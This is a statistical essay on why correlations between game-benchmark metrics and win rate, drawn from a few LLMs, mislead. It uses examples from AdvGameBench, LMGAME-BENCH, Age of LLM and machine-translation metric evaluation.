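A *p*-value below 0.05 is evidence against the hypothesis that the metric and win rate are unrelated, but it doesn't measure how strongly they are related. An *r* of 0.9 from six models has a *p* of about 0.015, yet the true correlation could be 0.33 or 0.99. A straight line would account for 11% of the variation in win rate if the correlation were 0.33 and 98% if it were 0.99, so this result is too imprecise to show whether the metric can replace win rate.

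Significant correlations from small studies also tend to be too high. With six models, a positive coefficient must exceed 0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive estimate is therefore at least 0.31 too high. When researchers publish only the metrics that pass this test, readers see mostly overestimates.

A large *p*-value is just as easy to misread. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, checks whether models had memorised the script of *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game, by measuring how closely each model's generated text resembles the real script. Among six models, the correlation between this similarity and leaderboard rank was −0.94 (rank 1 is the best, so models whose text was closer to the script tended to rank higher). The researchers then masked the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from evidence. *LMGAME-BENCH*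 concludes that the correlation "disappears" after these changes, but the coefficient was still −0.70, with a *p* of 0.12.

The correlation after the change is still negative, at −0.70, but with six models its interval runs from −0.96 to +0.26, which includes the −0.94 from before the change. The countermeasures may well have worked, but six models are too few to tell.

### Leaving out one model

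A simple test of a small study is to drop each model in turn and recompute the coefficient. These are the results for three pairs of measures, from the twelve averages that Yuan and colleagues publish:

| Models included | Over-correction risk and correction success | Over-correction risk and win rate | Correction success and win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | −0.51 | −0.63 | +0.96 |
| Without Qwen-Max | −0.77 | −0.83 | +0.96 |
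| Without ChatGPT-o3-mini | −0.31 | −0.51 | +0.95 |
| Without any one of the other ten | −0.42 to −0.57 | −0.56 to −0.66 | +0.96 to +0.98 |

Yuan and colleagues take the first pair as a sign that frequent revision may lower the quality of revisions. Removing a single model changes whether the data support this. The coefficient is −0.77 (*p* < 0.01) without Qwen-Max and −0.31 (*p* = 0.35) without ChatGPT-o3-mini. Qwen-Max weakens the correlation because it revises about as rarely as the strong model DeepSeek-R1, but only 17% of its revisions help. ChatGPT-o3-mini strengthens it because it revises least and succeeds most often.

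Removing Qwen-Max because it doesn't fit the trend would be cheating, since a model that revises rarely and badly is the kind of case that is hard to explain under the hypothesis. Twelve models don't settle whether the hypothesis is right.

The paper's text reports a correlation of −0.47 between over-correction risk and win rate (*p* = 0.13), but the averages in its table give −0.63 (*p* ≈ 0.03). The relationship is therefore significant only if the coefficient is calculated from the table. The paper also gives a second over-correction figure for o3-mini, 49.3%, but using it only moves the calculated coefficient to −0.58, so it does not explain the gap.

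### Models from the same family

The twelve models come from six companies, and four of them are from OpenAI. Models from one company often share training data and methods, and are sometimes built from the same earlier model. If a quirk of Qwen's training makes its models both overspend and lose, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Max are closer to one observation than to two. This matters for the over-budget rate because the two models that never overspent are both from OpenAI and the two that overspent most are both Qwen models. In the worst case, each company counts as one observation, so the sample size is six and the interval around −0.95 widens from [−0.99, −0.83] to [−0.99, −0.60].

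One can also average the scores of each company's models and correlate the six averages. The correlation between correction success and win rate then barely changes, from +0.96 to +0.95, but the correlation between over-correction risk and win rate weakens from −0.63 to −0.31.

The twelve models form nine same-company pairs, and in all nine the model with the lower revision rate has the higher win rate. Comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek shows only a weak association in the same direction. The coefficient of −0.63 combines the within-company and between-company patterns. It isn't obvious which a developer should care about, though someone choosing between two versions of their own model would presumably want the within-company comparison. Researchers could report both in a few lines.

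### Choosing the best and the worst

A researcher with a limited budget may test a few of the strongest models and a few of the weakest, to be sure of seeing a difference. This inflates *r*. If the relationship is a straight line, and the selection makes the spread (standard deviation) of the win rates *u* times as wide as in the full population, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

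If the true correlation is 0.5 and win rates are bell-shaped, testing only the top and bottom quarters of the models gives a correlation of 0.62 on average, and testing only the top and bottom tenths gives 0.72. The correlation rises without any improvement in the metric because the data leave out the middling models, where the metric would have made most of its mistakes.

AdvGameBench tested a full range of models, but selecting only some of them would have changed its correlations. Using only the three models with the highest correction success and the three with the lowest changes the coefficient with over-correction risk from −0.51 to −0.77, which is not significant with only six models. For the four models whose over-budget rates appear in the text, the two o3 models and the two Qwens, over-budget rate has a correlation with win rate of −1.00 to two decimal places. Any measure on which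 the o3 models resemble each other and the Qwens resemble each other would correlate with win rate nearly as strongly, even an irrelevant one such as the number of letters in the company's name.

By the same formula, a true correlation of 0.8 across all models shrinks to 0.55 in a study of only leading models, if their win rates are half as spread out. A metric can therefore look mediocre among the models people most want to compare, even if it works very well across all models.

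### Many metrics, few models

Inventing a metric and computing its correlation with win rate take little effort. If a researcher tests 20 independent metrics that are unrelated to winning, on average one will have a *p* below 0.05, and the chance that at least one does is 64%.

The correlation study in *LMGAME-BENCH* is much larger. It ranks eight models on 20 existing benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and vision, then correlates these rankings with the rankings in five of its games, which gives 100 coefficients from the same eight models. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlates strongly with mathematics and coding, and *Ace Attorney* with a language benchmark. In *Lmgame Bench*, their slides on the project, Hu, Huo and colleagues summarize this as "high correlation with other reasoning benchmarks".

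If all 100 true correlations were zero, about five would still pass the 0.05 test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests the threshold becomes 0.0005, and a Pearson coefficient from eight models would have to exceed about 0.94 to pass.

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at puzzles too, so chance is probably a smaller problem here than telling which benchmark a game resembles. In the published table of ranks, the eight models are in exactly the same order on a mathematics benchmark (LiveBench-Math), a test of visual reasoning (MMMU) and a leaderboard for vision models. Any game must therefore have the same rank correlation with all three, so these eight models can't show that Sokoban draws on mathematics and not on vision.

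*LMGAME-BENCH* also predicts the models' ranking in each game from five benchmark categories, using five weights and an offset. For four of the six games, the predictions correlate with the actual ranks at between 0.83 and 0.93. But an ordinary regression with five meaningless predictors and eight models explains 71% of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the printed weights is negative, which suggests a constraint that makes high correlations by chance less likely, and the correlation for the number puzzle *2048* is only 0.25. Still, the weights provide little evidence of what the games test until someone tries them on models that weren't used in the fitting.

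Readers often can't tell how many tests a researcher ran. When a paper reports one metric with a strong coefficient, the researcher may have tried a dozen metrics, or several definitions of the same metric, and reported only the one that worked. Researchers can solve this by writing down the metric and its formula before looking at the win rates, or by testing the chosen metric on a new set of models.

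### A cautious report

*Age of LLM*, the benchmark of one-on-one strategy games, reports its correlations carefully. Its data include 54 matches and 5,258 actions, but it uses the number of models, 15, as the sample size for its correlations. The correlation between the rate of illegal actions and points per match is −0.35 (*p* = 0.20, 95% interval from −0.73 to +0.17).

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws 15 models at random from the 15 tested, allowing repeats, and computes *r* for that sample. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap doesn't assume bell-shaped scores, but it can only resample the models tested, which limits it when there are few. Here its interval is close to the one from Fisher's method, −0.73 to +0.20.

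*Age of LLM* also reports a coefficient of only +0.19 for deliberation time, and a test of the difference between this coefficient and the one for legality gives a *p* of 0.0499. The paper does not conclude from this that legality matters more, because measured deliberation time depends partly on the company that serves the model. None of the five correlations it tested is significant after a Bonferroni correction, and it labels the link between reliability and winning exploratory.

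It also notes that two of its 15 models, Kimi 2.6 and Kimi K2.7 Code, belong to one family. Both make many illegal actions and lose most of their matches, and without them the coefficient is −0.19. It is −0.20 if only Grok 4.3, which has the highest illegal-action rate and no wins, is left out.

These results don't show that illegal actions are harmless. The models played between 3 and 15 matches each, against different opponents, so their points are noisy, and noise in the criterion pulls a coefficient towards zero. Given the interval, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to slightly positive.

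### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's *r* uses the actual distances between models, which makes it sensitive to any model that is far from the rest. Two other coefficients use only the order. Spearman's is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Kendall's, written τ, goes through all the pairs of models and checks whether the two measures put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

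Twelve models make 66 pairs. In 50 of them, the model with the higher over-correction risk has the lower correction success, and in the other 16 it has the higher success, so τ = (16 − 50) / 66 = −0.52.

| AdvGameBench pair | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-correction risk and correction success | −0.51 | −0.62 | −0.52 |
| Over-correction risk and win rate | −0.63 | −0.71 | −0.61 |
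| Correction success and win rate | +0.96 | +0.97 | +0.91 |

Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's coefficient on the same data, so a τ of 0.6 is not weaker evidence than a Spearman coefficient of 0.7.

The rank coefficients detect any steady rise or fall, even a curved one, and a single extreme model has less influence on them. Dropping o3-mini moves the Spearman coefficient in the first row from −0.62 to −0.50 and the Pearson coefficient from −0.51 to −0.31. But ranks ignore the size of differences. The two o3 models are practically tied, with win rates of 74.7% and 74.2%, yet reversing only those two lowers a metric's Kendall coefficient as much as reversing only ChatGPT-o3 and the next model down, DeepSeek-R1, whose win rate is 7.5 points lower.

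The choice of coefficient can also decide whether a result counts as significant. For the first row, the *p*-values are about 0.09 with Pearson, 0.03 with Spearman and 0.02 with Kendall. A researcher who chooses a coefficient after seeing these values has three chances to find a significant result. Reporting all three, with the scatter plot, avoids this problem.

### Outliers in machine translation

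Researchers in machine translation have argued about these matters for almost two decades. Human judgements of translation quality are slow and expensive, so developers use automatic metrics. The best known is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that compares metrics by how well they match human scores across a set of translation systems. These systems correspond to the models here, and the human score is the criterion. A typical language pair in the 2019 contest had 10 to 15 systems.

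Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 results and found that a few very bad systems had produced some of the highest correlations. For translation from English to German, the metric YiSi-2 correlated with human scores at 0.92 across 22 systems, but at −0.01 without the two outliers. It gave the worst systems low scores, but its scores were not informative about the quality of the other 20. Removing the outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81, which is still a real relationship, but the gap between BLEU and the better metrics became much wider.

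Outliers can also hide a relationship. In Gujarati-to-English translation, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 when one system it misjudged was included and +0.82 when that system was removed.

The correlation was even less reliable in very small samples. Mathur and colleagues sorted the German-to-English systems by quality and computed the correlation for four neighbouring systems at a time. BLEU had a correlation of −1 for the systems ranked first to fourth and +1 for those ranked second to fifth, even though the two groups share three of their four systems.

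To decide what counts as an outlier, they take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by a robust measure of spread:

$$\frac{s_i - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|}$$

The outlier rule excludes any system with a result beyond ±2.5. It applies only to the human scores, because an unusual metric score for a system with an ordinary human score may be a real error by the metric. Applied to the win rates in AdvGameBench, the rule finds no outliers, since the most extreme model, Qwen-Plus, is at −1.4. The rule therefore also gives no reason to remove Qwen-Max.

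WMT has repeatedly changed the statistic it uses to judge metrics. According to Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, it used Spearman's coefficient from 2007 to 2013 but found that this penalized metrics for reversing systems of almost equal quality. From 2014 to 2020 it used Pearson's, which gave outliers too much weight. In 2021 it moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as the human judges. Pairwise accuracy is Kendall's τ rescaled to (τ + 1) / 2, so it again penalizes metrics for reversing nearly equal systems. It is also coarse; in one language pair in 2022, 21 metrics received only 11 different scores.

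Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024. For each pair of systems, one computes a *p*-value for the hypothesis that the first is better, once from the human scores and once from the metric. A value near 0 means confidence that the first is better, near 1 that the second is, and near 0.5 that they are tied. The metric's credit for the pair is

$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

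If the human judges clearly favor one system (*p* = 0.01) and the metric favors it only weakly (0.30), the metric scores 0.71 instead of 1. If the judges see a near tie (0.50) and the metric strongly favors one system (0.01), it scores 0.51 even if it picks the same winner. One terrible system can't dominate the result, because a *p*-value can't go below 0. When Thompson and colleagues removed systems at random, the ranking of the metrics changed less under this measure than under plain pairwise accuracy.

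WMT kept soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems the next year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported results for around 20 systems per language pair. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* also uses the measure. In its 2026 task description, WMT again promises to rank metrics by how well they match human scores, but does not specify the exact measure.

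Game researchers could adopt soft pairwise accuracy with little effort, since they can compute a *p*-value for the difference between any two agents from the results of individual games. The measure would treat the two o3 models as nearly tied, which they are. But it doesn't increase the sample size, because the 66 pairs in AdvGameBench still come from only twelve models, each of which appears in eleven pairs.

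### What a few models can settle

Small samples are better for refuting strong claims than for supporting them. Suppose a metric needs a correlation of perhaps 0.9 with win rate to stand in for it, and six models give a coefficient of zero. The 95% interval runs from −0.81 to +0.81, so the metric has almost certainly failed, unless the win rates themselves are mostly luck. With twelve models, a coefficient of zero rules out anything above 0.57. A researcher can therefore discard a bad metric after a cheap pilot study and spend the money on a better one.

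A few models can also show that a metric separates broad tiers. The four models with the highest win rates in AdvGameBench all have a correction success of at least 63%. The next four have between 45% and 62%, and the bottom four have 35% or less. If correction success were unrelated to win rate, three tiers of four would match this exactly only once in 34,650 tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the tiers were chosen after seeing the data and some models belong to the same family, but no reasonable allowance for either would bring the probability near 1 in 20.

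It is easier to separate strong agents from weak ones than to rank agents of similar strength, but most users of a metric want to do the latter. In machine translation, Mathur and colleagues looked at pairs of systems whose BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant amount. Human judges saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs less than three points apart, and in about a quarter of those three to five points apart. Large gaps in BLEU were therefore informative, but most papers reported gaps of one or two points, which were weak evidence that one system was better.

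Sampling error does not explain every strong coefficient. The correlation between correction success and win rate holds when any one model is removed, when model families are averaged, and when ranks replace raw values, so it is unlikely to be an accident of which twelve models Yuan and colleagues chose. But a correction often counts as successful because it turned a loss into a win, which also raises the win rate.

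## Correlations built in by definition or shared data

Suppose a company checks whether a reasoning test picks good employees by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate high scorers more generously, and the test will seem to predict performance even if it doesn't. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from a society of workplace psychologists, gives a similar example and calls the problem criterion contamination. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) instructed US employers to keep test scores out of any judgement of employees used as a criterion.

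In games, criterion contamination means that a metric correlates with win rate because the same factor enters both, by definition or through shared data. That factor can be a rule of the game, luck in a particular set of matches, or a software bug.

### Overspending and forfeits

In AdvGameBench, a plan that goes over budget forfeits the match. Let *b* be the share of rounds in which a model overspends, and *q* the share that it wins of the rounds in which it stays within budget. Then

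$$\mathrm{WR} = (1-b)\,q$$

Twelve hypothetical models are equally skilled, each winning 60% of the rounds in which it stays within budget. They differ only in how often they overspend, from 0% to 50% of rounds in even steps. If each plays 360 rounds, the expected correlation between over-budget rate and win rate is about −0.97.

Yuan and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.95 between overspending and win rate. A correlation this strong would appear even if the models that overspend were otherwise just as good at the game, so it can't by itself show that budget discipline reflects good planning.

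For any metric, simulating agents that differ only in the shared ingredient can show whether the correlation appears anyway. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* used a similar test in metabolism research, generating unrelated values of resting and total energy use for 100 imaginary people. Subtracting resting from total energy use gave the energy used in activity, which correlated negatively with resting energy use although nothing biological linked them.

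The simulation shows only what the forfeit rule could produce. To find how much of the real −0.95 correlation came from the rule, one can recompute the win rates without the forfeited rounds. The last column below does this for the four models with stated over-budget rates by dividing each win rate by the share of turns within budget. This assumes that the model forfeited one round for every turn in which it overspent.

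| Model | Over budget (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o3-mini | 0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen-Max | 45 | 30.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 50 | 25.6 | 51.2 |

Without the forfeits, the gap between o3-mini and Qwen-Plus shrinks from 49 points to about 23. The forfeit rule therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap, and the Qwen models also seem to play worse when they keep to the budget. This is better evidence that overspending goes with weak planning than the correlation of −0.95 is, though it comes from four models in two families.

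Removing the rounds a model forfeited has its own weakness, because the model may stay within budget mostly in rounds where an obvious plan that uses little of the budget is good enough, and those rounds may be easier to win. Someone with the match records should also remove the rounds the opponent forfeited, since those wins provide no evidence about the model's plan.

How much of the correlation is built in depends on the penalty the designers chose. If the simulator had cancelled the last purchase instead of forfeiting the match, the correlation across the same twelve models would probably have been weaker, even if their planning had been the same.

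*Age of LLM* has a milder penalty. A model may take up to three actions per turn, and an illegal one wastes its slot but not the turn. On average, each player took about 49 actions per match and wasted fewer than three. A wasted action can occasionally matter a lot, because the engine also rejects a nuclear launch if the player lacks the uranium or hasn't found the enemy base. But GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches with an illegal-action rate of 5.6%, the benchmark average, while Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate, 1.1%, and lost three of its five. The rules create so little of the link between illegal actions and losing that a strong correlation in *Age of LLM* would have been more impressive than one in AdvGameBench, but the correlation it found was weak.

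### Correction success without any correcting

Correction success, which correlates with win rate at +0.96, also overlaps with winning by definition. A correction counts as successful if it removes a rule violation, which prevents a forfeit, or if it turns a loss into a win.

Suppose a model plans every round as if it had never played before. If it wins 40% of its rounds, it also wins 40% of the rounds that follow a loss. If correction success is the share of losses followed by a win, it equals the model's win rate. Across a set of such models with different win rates, the two measures would correlate almost perfectly, although none of the models can learn from a loss.

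The real results look much like those of the imaginary models. Correction success and win rate differ by about five points on average, and by more than ten for only one of the twelve models, Qwen-Max. The match isn't exact, because counting removed violations raises correction success and the clustering of losses against difficult opponents lowers it. Still, high correction success mostly shows that a model's plans tend to win, whether or not they are revisions.

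One could measure skill at revising by comparing a model's revised plans with its first attempts. ChatGPT-o3 and o3-mini each won 58.3% of their first rounds, and their correction success is 73.7% and 78.6%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 won 75.0% of its first rounds, but its correction success is 63.3%. By this comparison, the two o3 models appear to gain from feedback while DeepSeek-R1 does not, a difference that the +0.96 correlation does not show.

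But the samples are small. The percentages for the three games are consistent with only 14 revisions by o3-mini, 11 of them successful. A fair comparison would also use the same opponents and roles for first attempts and revisions.

### Formulas with a term in common

Statisticians in medicine call a related problem mathematical coupling: one variable contains all or part of the other. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes a dispute over whether patients' recovery depends on how impaired they were at first. Recovery is the final score minus the first score, so the first score is on both sides of the correlation. If the first score *X* and the final score *Y* are unrelated and equally spread out, with variance σ², then

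$$r(X,\,Y-X) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

The same thing can happen whenever a game study relates an agent's starting level to its improvement. Yuan and colleagues plot first-round win rate against improvement slope. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1's high start and later decline reflect a rigid strategy, and that the o3 models' low start and later rise reflect flexible planning. A least-squares slope through five rounds with win rates $w_1$ to $w_5$ is

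$$\beta = \frac{-2w_1 - w_2 + w_4 + 2w_5}{10}$$

The slope gives the first round's win rate a negative weight. If the five win rates differed only by luck, the first would correlate with the slope at −0.63. Real differences in skill between the models weaken this correlation, but a model that is lucky in its first round will still tend to look rigid. Measuring the starting level on one set of series and the slope on another removes the problem.

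A shared denominator also creates correlations. As *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that if three unrelated variables *x*, *y* and *z* have the same relative spread, *x/z* and *y/z* correlate at about 0.5. Several StarCraft II metrics divide by game length, including spending per minute and effective actions per minute. If a researcher uses one of these to validate another, some of the correlation may come from dividing both by game length.

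### The same games on both axes

Even when the metric isn't part of winning, researchers usually compute it from the same matches as the win rate. Suppose the metric is the average number of units an agent has halfway through a game. A lucky starting position gives the agent more units and also helps it win. Lucky agents therefore score too high on both measures, and unlucky agents score too low on both. This produces a positive correlation across agents that doesn't come from differences in their abilities.

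Independent noise lowers a correlation, as in Spearman's attenuation formula. Correlated noise adds a second term. If $R_m$ and $R_w$ are the reliabilities of the metric and the win rate, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_m R_w} + c\,\sqrt{(1-R_m)(1-R_w)}$$

Suppose the true correlation between the metric and win rate is 0.30, and their errors correlate at 0.8 when both are measured on the same games. Suppose also that win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points around 50%, as in the earlier example on reliability, and that the metric is as reliable as win rate.

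| Games behind each measure | Expected *r*, separate games | Expected *r*, same games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With ten games per agent, a mediocre metric looks nearly twice as good as it is. As the number of games grows, both columns approach 0.30, one from below and the other from above. A coefficient that falls as researchers add games may therefore have been inflated by shared data.

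Shared luck can't explain much of the −0.95 correlation in AdvGameBench, where each model played 360 rounds. If the over-budget rate is as reliable as the win rate, the second term is at most 0.02, or 0.11 on the pessimistic assumption that all five rounds in a series end the same way. Shared luck matters far more in studies with only a handful of matches per model.

Companies that run online experiments have studied this problem in detail. They show two versions of a website to random groups of customers to learn which is better in the long run, but long-run profit is noisy and takes a long time to measure. So they look for a proxy that they can measure quickly and whose effects matched the long-run effects in past experiments. In our case, each model corresponds to an experiment and each game corresponds to a customer.

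*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Netflix. Across 96 comparisons, the line relating long-term to short-term effects was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with fifteen million, because the two measures shared noise. Shared noise can even reverse the sign of a relationship. For example, people who click more may also buy more, while a change that makes a site more "click-baity" raises clicks and lowers purchases.

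One of their corrections subtracts the noise. Translated to games, with *N* games per agent, it is

$$\text{cov}_{\text{true}} = \text{cov}_{\text{observed}} - \frac{\text{cov}_{\text{within}}}{N}$$

where the within term is the covariance between the metric and the result across single games by the same agent. At Netflix, a correction of this kind removed about 63% of the bias in the typical case. Another of their methods needs no subtraction. It pairs the result of each game with the metric's average over all the agent's other games, so that no game is ever compared with itself.

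The simplest remedy is to split the games into halves A and B and correlate the metric from one half with the win rate from the other. Since each half has fewer games, the coefficient shrinks. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, a study of 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, uses the halves to undo this as well. With *m* for the metric and *w* for the criterion, the estimate is

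$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[\text{cov}(m_A, w_B) + \text{cov}(m_B, w_A)\right]}{\sqrt{\text{cov}(m_A, m_B)\;\text{cov}(w_A, w_B)}}$$

This estimate is free of shared luck but very noisy. It came out above 1 for 16 of the 69 proxies in the Zalando data, so Provenzano used only the order of the estimates. With twelve models instead of 262 experiments, it would be even noisier unless each model had played a great many games.

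Provenzano also argues that removing the shared noise can make proxies harder to rank. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the long-run outcome and proxy B has 0.8, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise recovers the true covariances, but it narrows the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 without making the estimates more precise. Ranking A above B as reliably as before would then take sixteen times as many experiments.

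Something like this happened in the Zalando data, because the proxies with the most shared noise also tended to be the best ones (a Spearman correlation of 0.65). In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, while the strongest correction put only 64% in the right order. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%.

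This is a good argument for picking the best of many metrics using an unreliable criterion, such as the outcome at Zalando, which had a reliability of only about 0.10. It is much less useful for defending a single metric, because the evidence is then the size of the coefficient, which shared noise inflates. Provenzano separates these two uses when testing the chosen proxies. When decisions were judged on the same customers used to make them, the apparent payoff more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562. In games, shared noise from a forfeit rule is also a poor guide to quality, since it would favour whichever metric overlaps most with winning.

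Splitting the games does nothing about a shared definition. A model that overspends in half of its odd-numbered series will overspend in about half of its even-numbered ones, and will forfeit those too. For the twelve equally skilled models in the simulation above, taking the over-budget rate from one half of the rounds and the win rate from the other changes the expected correlation only from −0.97 to −0.92. (In AdvGameBench the split should keep each series of five rounds together, because a model's plan in one round depends on the last.)

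### Moves that no model made

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined 1,855 games between seven models and withdrew several of their own published findings. Their benchmark had four games meant to measure four kinds of reasoning about other players, plus an auction for comparison.

The main fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then entered a fixed move and recorded it as the model's choice. In a bluffing game, this happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's, and the fixed move was never a bluff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, the fixed move was betrayal, and it replaced 78% of Kimi K2's moves. In the auction, the fixed move was the theoretically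 optimal bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid expertly.

Whenever Kimi K2 returned an empty answer, a program substituted a fixed move. In one game that move was betrayal, which did very well because the opponents mostly cooperated, and the first version of the study credited the model with well-timed betrayals. In the bluffing game, the fixed move did badly. The fault therefore raised one of the model's ratings and lowered another, and across the models the two ratings correlated at −0.82. With only valid data, from five models, the correlation was +0.04.

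The headline result of the first version was another correlation, of −0.95, between ratings for bluffing and ratings for judging a partner's confidence. It suggested a trade-off between outwitting people and understanding them. Correcting how the ratings were calculated changed the correlation to −0.81. For the only four models with enough valid moves in both games, it was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85. With four models, the test that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used can't give a *p*-value below 0.083, however strong the correlation is. They concluded that their data can neither establish nor refute the trade-off.

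Correcting the correlation requires removing the games against the faulty models as well as leaving those models off the scatter plot. With their original ratings, the same four models gave a correlation of −0.98. Those ratings were wrong because the four models had earned points against opponents whose moves the software had made up, which raised ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points.

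One of the four games could not distinguish between the models because both players always received the same score. The players tried to converge on the same word, and every match counted as a draw, so every model kept its starting rating of 1,500.

These faults are hard to see in a table of results, since an invented move looks like any other. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found them by comparing each recorded move with the model's raw answer and marking it valid only if the two matched. They also checked their bluff-rate calculation against the raw transcripts and found a separate mistake. They had reported that two models' bluff rates fell to zero when the instructions were reworded, but the zeros were missing data. The true rates were between 58% and 67%.

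Better software would avoid the problem. *Age of LLM* prompts a model again when its answer is unreadable. If three attempts fail, it pauses the match and reruns the turn later, so it never records a failed answer as a decision to wait.

### A part of winning can still be worth reporting

Someone might object that this is too strict. Overspending lowers the win rate because it is one of the ways to lose, but that doesn't make it useless to measure, just as football coaches still count own goals even though they are part of the score.

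This argument does justify reporting the over-budget rate. The rate shows that Qwen-Plus forfeits about half of its rounds before the fighting starts. If its developers fixed that, and the repaired plans won as often as those already within budget, its win rate would rise from 26% to about 51%, still far below o3-mini's. The developers can learn what to fix and how much improvement to expect from the forfeit rule and a simple count, without a correlation.

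The objection does not make the −0.95 evidence for anything further. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* notes that most authors call correlations between coupled variables spurious or at least problematic, but explain why in ambiguous and diverse ways. "Spurious" is a confusing word here, since models that overspend more do win less, but the forfeit rule makes that unsurprising. A researcher who wants independent evidence could correlate the over-budget rate with the win rate in rounds where nobody forfeited, or with success in a different game where overspending carries no automatic penalty.

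## Whether the metric measures the ability it names

The third premise, that the metric measures a particular ability such as planning, deception or opponent modelling, can still be false even if the metric shares no rule with win rate, the two come from different games, and the correlation holds across many models. A model in AdvGameBench may go over budget because it plans badly, adds up the prices wrongly, or overlooks the limit in the rules. Each of these faults would make it lose more often, so the correlation with win rate can't show which one the metric is measuring.

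### Why correlation doesn't carry across

Correlation doesn't pass along a chain because planning and the metric can each have a part that is unrelated to win rate. Let *a* again be the correlation between planning and win rate, and *b* the one between the metric and win rate. Put planning (*P*), win rate (*W*) and the metric (*M*) on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split planning and the metric into a part that follows win rate and a remainder that doesn't:

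$$P = aW + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;U, \qquad M = bW + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

The remainders *U* and *V* are uncorrelated with win rate. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over models gives

$$r_{PM} = ab + r_{UV}\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The study measures *b*, and one might make a reasonable guess at *a*. But the study does not measure $r_{UV}$, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

| Both correlations with win rate | Lowest possible *r* between ability and metric | Middle of the range |
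|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

In every row, the correlation between the metric and the ability could be as high as 1. If each correlates with win rate at 0.8, which would be excellent by the standards of this field, their correlation with each other could still be as low as 0.28.

Correlations at the lower end of the range can occur in practice. Suppose that winning depends equally on planning and arithmetic, which are unrelated across models. Each then correlates with win rate at 0.71. A metric that records arithmetic perfectly has the same correlation with win rate but zero correlation with planning. Significance, a statistics magazine, gives a real example from baseball, in which three statistics about the same players have pairwise correlations of 0.53, 0.29 and −0.10, though one unusual player may account for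 the negative sign.

If we know only *a* and *b*, some correlation between the metric and planning is a more sensible first guess than the worst case. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that if the three variables are "generic", meaning that every arrangement consistent with *a* and *b* is equally likely, the expected correlation is the middle of the range, *ab*. But we usually know more than *a* and *b*. A commenter on the post observes that correlation often passes along a causal chain, or between two effects of one cause, but not between two causes of one effect. Winning is an effect of many abilities, so a metric's correlation with winning is weak evidence that it correlates with any one of them.

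### General capability as a rival explanation

However, language models that are good at one task tend to be good at most others, so a metric can correlate with win rate without measuring the ability it names. Suppose a planning metric and win rate each correlate at 0.9 with general capability across tasks and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A chemistry exam that met the same conditions would also correlate at 0.81 with win rate.

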